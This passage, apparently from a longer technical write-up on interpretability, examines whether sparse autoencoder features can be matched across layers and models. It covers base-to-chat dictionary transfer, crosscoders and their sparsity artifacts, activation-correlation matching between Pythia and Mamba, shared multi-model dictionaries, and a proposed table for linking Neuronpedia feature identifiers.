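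Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that many features pass from one layer to the next, but others resemble logical combinations of earlier features or become more specialised. Linking each feature to only one partner would therefore not be enough, as with split features.

### A base model and its tuned version

A chat model is a base model that has been trained further, and this training usually changes the activations so little that one dictionary works for both. According to *SAEs Usually Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, base dictionaries worked about as well as chat dictionaries on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They failed on the original Gemma 2B and on unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports similarly good transfer for Gemma 2 9B. It suggests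 this is because tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few new ones for chat.

Neuronpedia appears to apply one dictionary to two models. Its README lists gemmascope-res-16k for gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, but doesn't say where the dictionary's weights are stored. They are probably from the dictionary trained on the base model, because *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) notes that Gemma Scope had dictionaries only for the base version at this size. In that paper's test of the same combination, replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.8631 in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model, a difference of less than 3%.

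If the base and chat models use the same dictionary weights, feature 3124 of 20-gemmascope-res-16k has the same decoder direction in both. The cosine similarity between the two directions is then always 1, so only the feature's activations and effects are worth comparing. Gemma-2-9B-IT, by contrast, has a dictionary with its own weights, so an index there may refer to a different feature than it does in a base dictionary.

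A dictionary can transfer well on average and still fail on particular directions. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the direction associated with refusing requests in a Gemma chat model. A chat dictionary reconstructed this direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for a base dictionary.

Dictionaries also seem to transfer less well at the last layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found this in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a base dictionary for the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B explained only 50% of the variance in the chat model's activations. A previous check had given 82%, but it used activations from four layers earlier. Even so, intervening on the selected features at the correct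 point flipped the model's response in all 30 cases tested, so a dictionary that transfers poorly overall can still contain useful features.

### Crosscoders

Applying a base dictionary to a chat model cannot reveal features that exist only in the chat model. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learn one dictionary from several layers or models at once. For models $A$ and $B$, a basic version is

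$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)$$

$$\hat{x}_A = D_A f + c_A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = D_B f + c_B$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' activations on the same text. Each feature has one strength but two decoder directions, one per model, so no matching is necessary afterwards. If a feature's direction has length zero in one model, the usual reading is that the feature belongs only to the other.

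That reading can be wrong. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that the sparsity penalty can shrink a direction to zero in a model that does have the concept. Suppose a feature should contribute $c$ to one model's activation. The crosscoder picks the contribution $u$ that minimises the squared error plus the penalty:

$$(c - u)^2 + \lambda u, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u = \max\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

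With $\lambda$ = 0.4, a concept that should contribute 2 to the chat model and 0.15 to the base model contributes 1.8 and 0 instead. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model although both models represent the concept. Most of the "chat-only" features in the standard crosscoder had this problem or a related one.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model and others for both before training begins. An exclusive feature is then guaranteed to contribute to only one model's reconstruction, but it may still be hard to understand. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features in ordinary crosscoders tended to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things.

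"Shared" features need checking too. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes features whose decoder vectors have similar lengths in both models but point in nearly opposite directions. The opposite directions may mean little if the models' coordinates do not correspond, but they show that the length test ignores direction. In crosscoders that cover several layers, *fmxcoders* reports that one or two layers drive a typical feature's activation, even though its decoder lengths are similar across all the layers.

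### Matching unrelated models by activation

Separately trained models have different coordinates, but they can read the same text. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size, which has no attention layers. They ran both on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature $i$, found the Mamba feature with the most similar activations:

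$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}(v_i, w_j)$$

Here $v_i$ and $w_j$ are the two features' strengths on every token, and $\mathrm{corr}$ is the correlation used earlier for two dictionaries of one model. For comparison, they also retrained the Pythia dictionaries and used a second Pythia model:

| Comparison | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| One Pythia model, retrained dictionaries | 0.81 |
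| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

The average correlation between Pythia and Mamba features is 0.74. Retraining the dictionaries on a single model gives 0.81, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation may come from the dictionaries rather than from differences between the models. Individual neurons showed almost no correspondence between the two architectures.

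Matching features tended to occur at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in Pythia's layer 3 of 12 usually had its match near Mamba's layer 6 of 24. If this holds for Gemma, the two Gemma "source" entries are a poor pair, because one comes from halfway through its model and the other from about three-quarters through. The dictionary to search in Gemma-2-2B would be 12-gemmascope-res-16k, which is also halfway through.

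Their densities are another bad sign. If each feature were simply on or off, with densities $p$ and $q$ and $p$ the smaller, their correlation could not exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

If two features fire on 0.087% and 17.976% of tokens, the correlation between whether they fire can be at most about 0.06. The correlation between their activation values could be higher if the Gemma-2-2B feature activates much more strongly on "source" than on everything else, but checking this would require running the models.

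Correlating feature activations across two models also requires the models to divide text into the same tokens, as the Gemma 2 models do. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) includes Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B among the models it compares. It pairs features by activation, then tests whether features that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other. One of its measures compares the distances $\lVert d_i - d_j \rVert$ within each model, which stay the same if the feature space is rotated.

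The middle layers of several pairs of models were much more alike by these measures than random pairings would be. But Lan and colleagues had removed feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and kept only those whose strongest examples shared a word. Their result therefore applies to the selected features, not to whole dictionaries.

### One dictionary for several language models

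Research in 2026 has extended shared dictionaries to models with different tokenizers. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one on four models of about a billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They cut the text wherever all four tokenizers had reached the same point. Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which produces a list of feature strengths $a_m$, and all the models together choose which 128 features to use:

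$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

Dividing by the length of $a_m$ stops a model with large activations from dominating the choice. In half of the training steps, the choice is based on a single random model instead, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. Feature 500 then has the same number in every model, but each model has its own decoder direction for it.

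The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate dictionaries matched afterwards. Ognev and colleagues could also add a model later by training only its encoder and decoder, which left the existing features and labels unchanged. The feature numbers still do not identify canonical units, because the dictionary had two features for "United".

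Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, translate every model's activations into a common space and then train an ordinary sparse autoencoder there. On the same text, two models' sets of 32 active features had about 24 in common, whereas random sets would almost never share even one. This is an overlap of about 0.60, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The result held for an OLMo model added after training. However, Kim and colleagues had screened out models that were hard to align, so the result does not show that every pair of models would overlap this much.

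Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, go further and learn one set of directions shared by all the models, plus a private set for each model. They tested this only on image models.

### Does a match show a shared concept?

The argument that a match between two models shows a shared concept needs four premises:

1. The features are active on the same text far more often than chance would explain.
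2. They respond to what the text means, and not just to particular words.
3. The agreement comes from the models, and not from a training method that forces features to agree.
4. Both models use the feature in a similar way.

Chance matches are a serious risk only for very rare features. Wang and colleagues searched nearly 590,000 Mamba features for each match. Suppose every feature were active on ten random tokens out of the million, always at the same strength. About 59 of the candidates would share one token with a given Pythia feature, for a correlation of 0.1, but sharing the seven tokens needed for a correlation of 0.7 would be practically impossible. But if a feature was active only once in the sample, another could match it perfectly by chance. Real features don't activate on random tokens, so random pairings of real features, like those Lan and colleagues used, are a better baseline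 than this calculation.

The premise that matched features share a meaning has much weaker support. Wang and colleagues inspected their matches and found that the pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly features for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both clearly responded to the same theme. The highest correlations are therefore the weakest evidence of a shared concept. For example, two models can both have a feature for the token " source" without representing the idea of an origin.

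Ognev and colleagues ran a stricter test, writing eight pairs of contrasting texts for each of 13 families of concepts from earlier research. To pass, a feature had to respond in the right direction in all four models, and its strongest examples in other text had to fit the concept. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a related topic instead. One feature that passed, for evaluative language, worked in two languages, so it could not have been responding to just one word.

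Wang and colleagues trained their dictionaries separately, so nothing in training pushed the features to match. Because SharedSAE's training rewards agreement directly, Ognev and colleagues also selected each model's features independently. The features still agreed better than those in earlier shared dictionaries.

The evidence that different models use matched features in similar ways is only moderate. In SharedSAE, the output scores that Arad and colleagues proposed for choosing steering features had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. Steering with the same feature often moved the models towards the same concept, but this never worked with features for single tokens. Even when a feature's activations match across models, a steering result from one model may not hold in another.

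Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, so their similarities may reflect that dataset. This weakens the case that any capable model would learn the same concepts, but it doesn't refute the claim that both models have a particular concept, since models have to learn concepts from some text. Ognev and colleagues got nearly the same results when they tested their dictionary on Wikipedia, which rules out a quirk of the test text but not the influence of the four models' training data.

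Running the near-miss sentences suggested earlier through all four "source" features would show whether they have more in common than a word.

### A table that links identifiers

Links like those suggested earlier for duplicates could also join features from different layers and models, but each link would need a fuller record:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Both identifiers and the versions of the weights | A replaced file could invalidate the link |
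| Method, and any map between the models | A cosine of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.7 mean different things |
| Score and threshold | Users may want a stricter standard |
| Score of the next-best match | A close second suggests a split feature or a weak match |
| Direction of the search | Feature A's best match may itself have a better match than A |
| Text, number of tokens and token alignment | Rare features need large samples, and the kind of text affects the result |
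| Score of random pairs | It shows how much agreement to expect by chance |

No published table of this kind seems to cover Neuronpedia's identifiers across models. Partial records exist for single models. Balagansky and colleagues published a few example paths through the layers of Gemma-2-2B, and Lerner and colleagues built a graph viewer that shows each feature's closest neighbours in the next layer.

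A shared dictionary would remove the need for such a table among the models it covers, because each feature would have the same number in all of them. It would not replace the entries already on the site, so anyone connecting gpt2-small/6-res-jb/498 to a feature in the new dictionary would still have to match the two and record how they did it.
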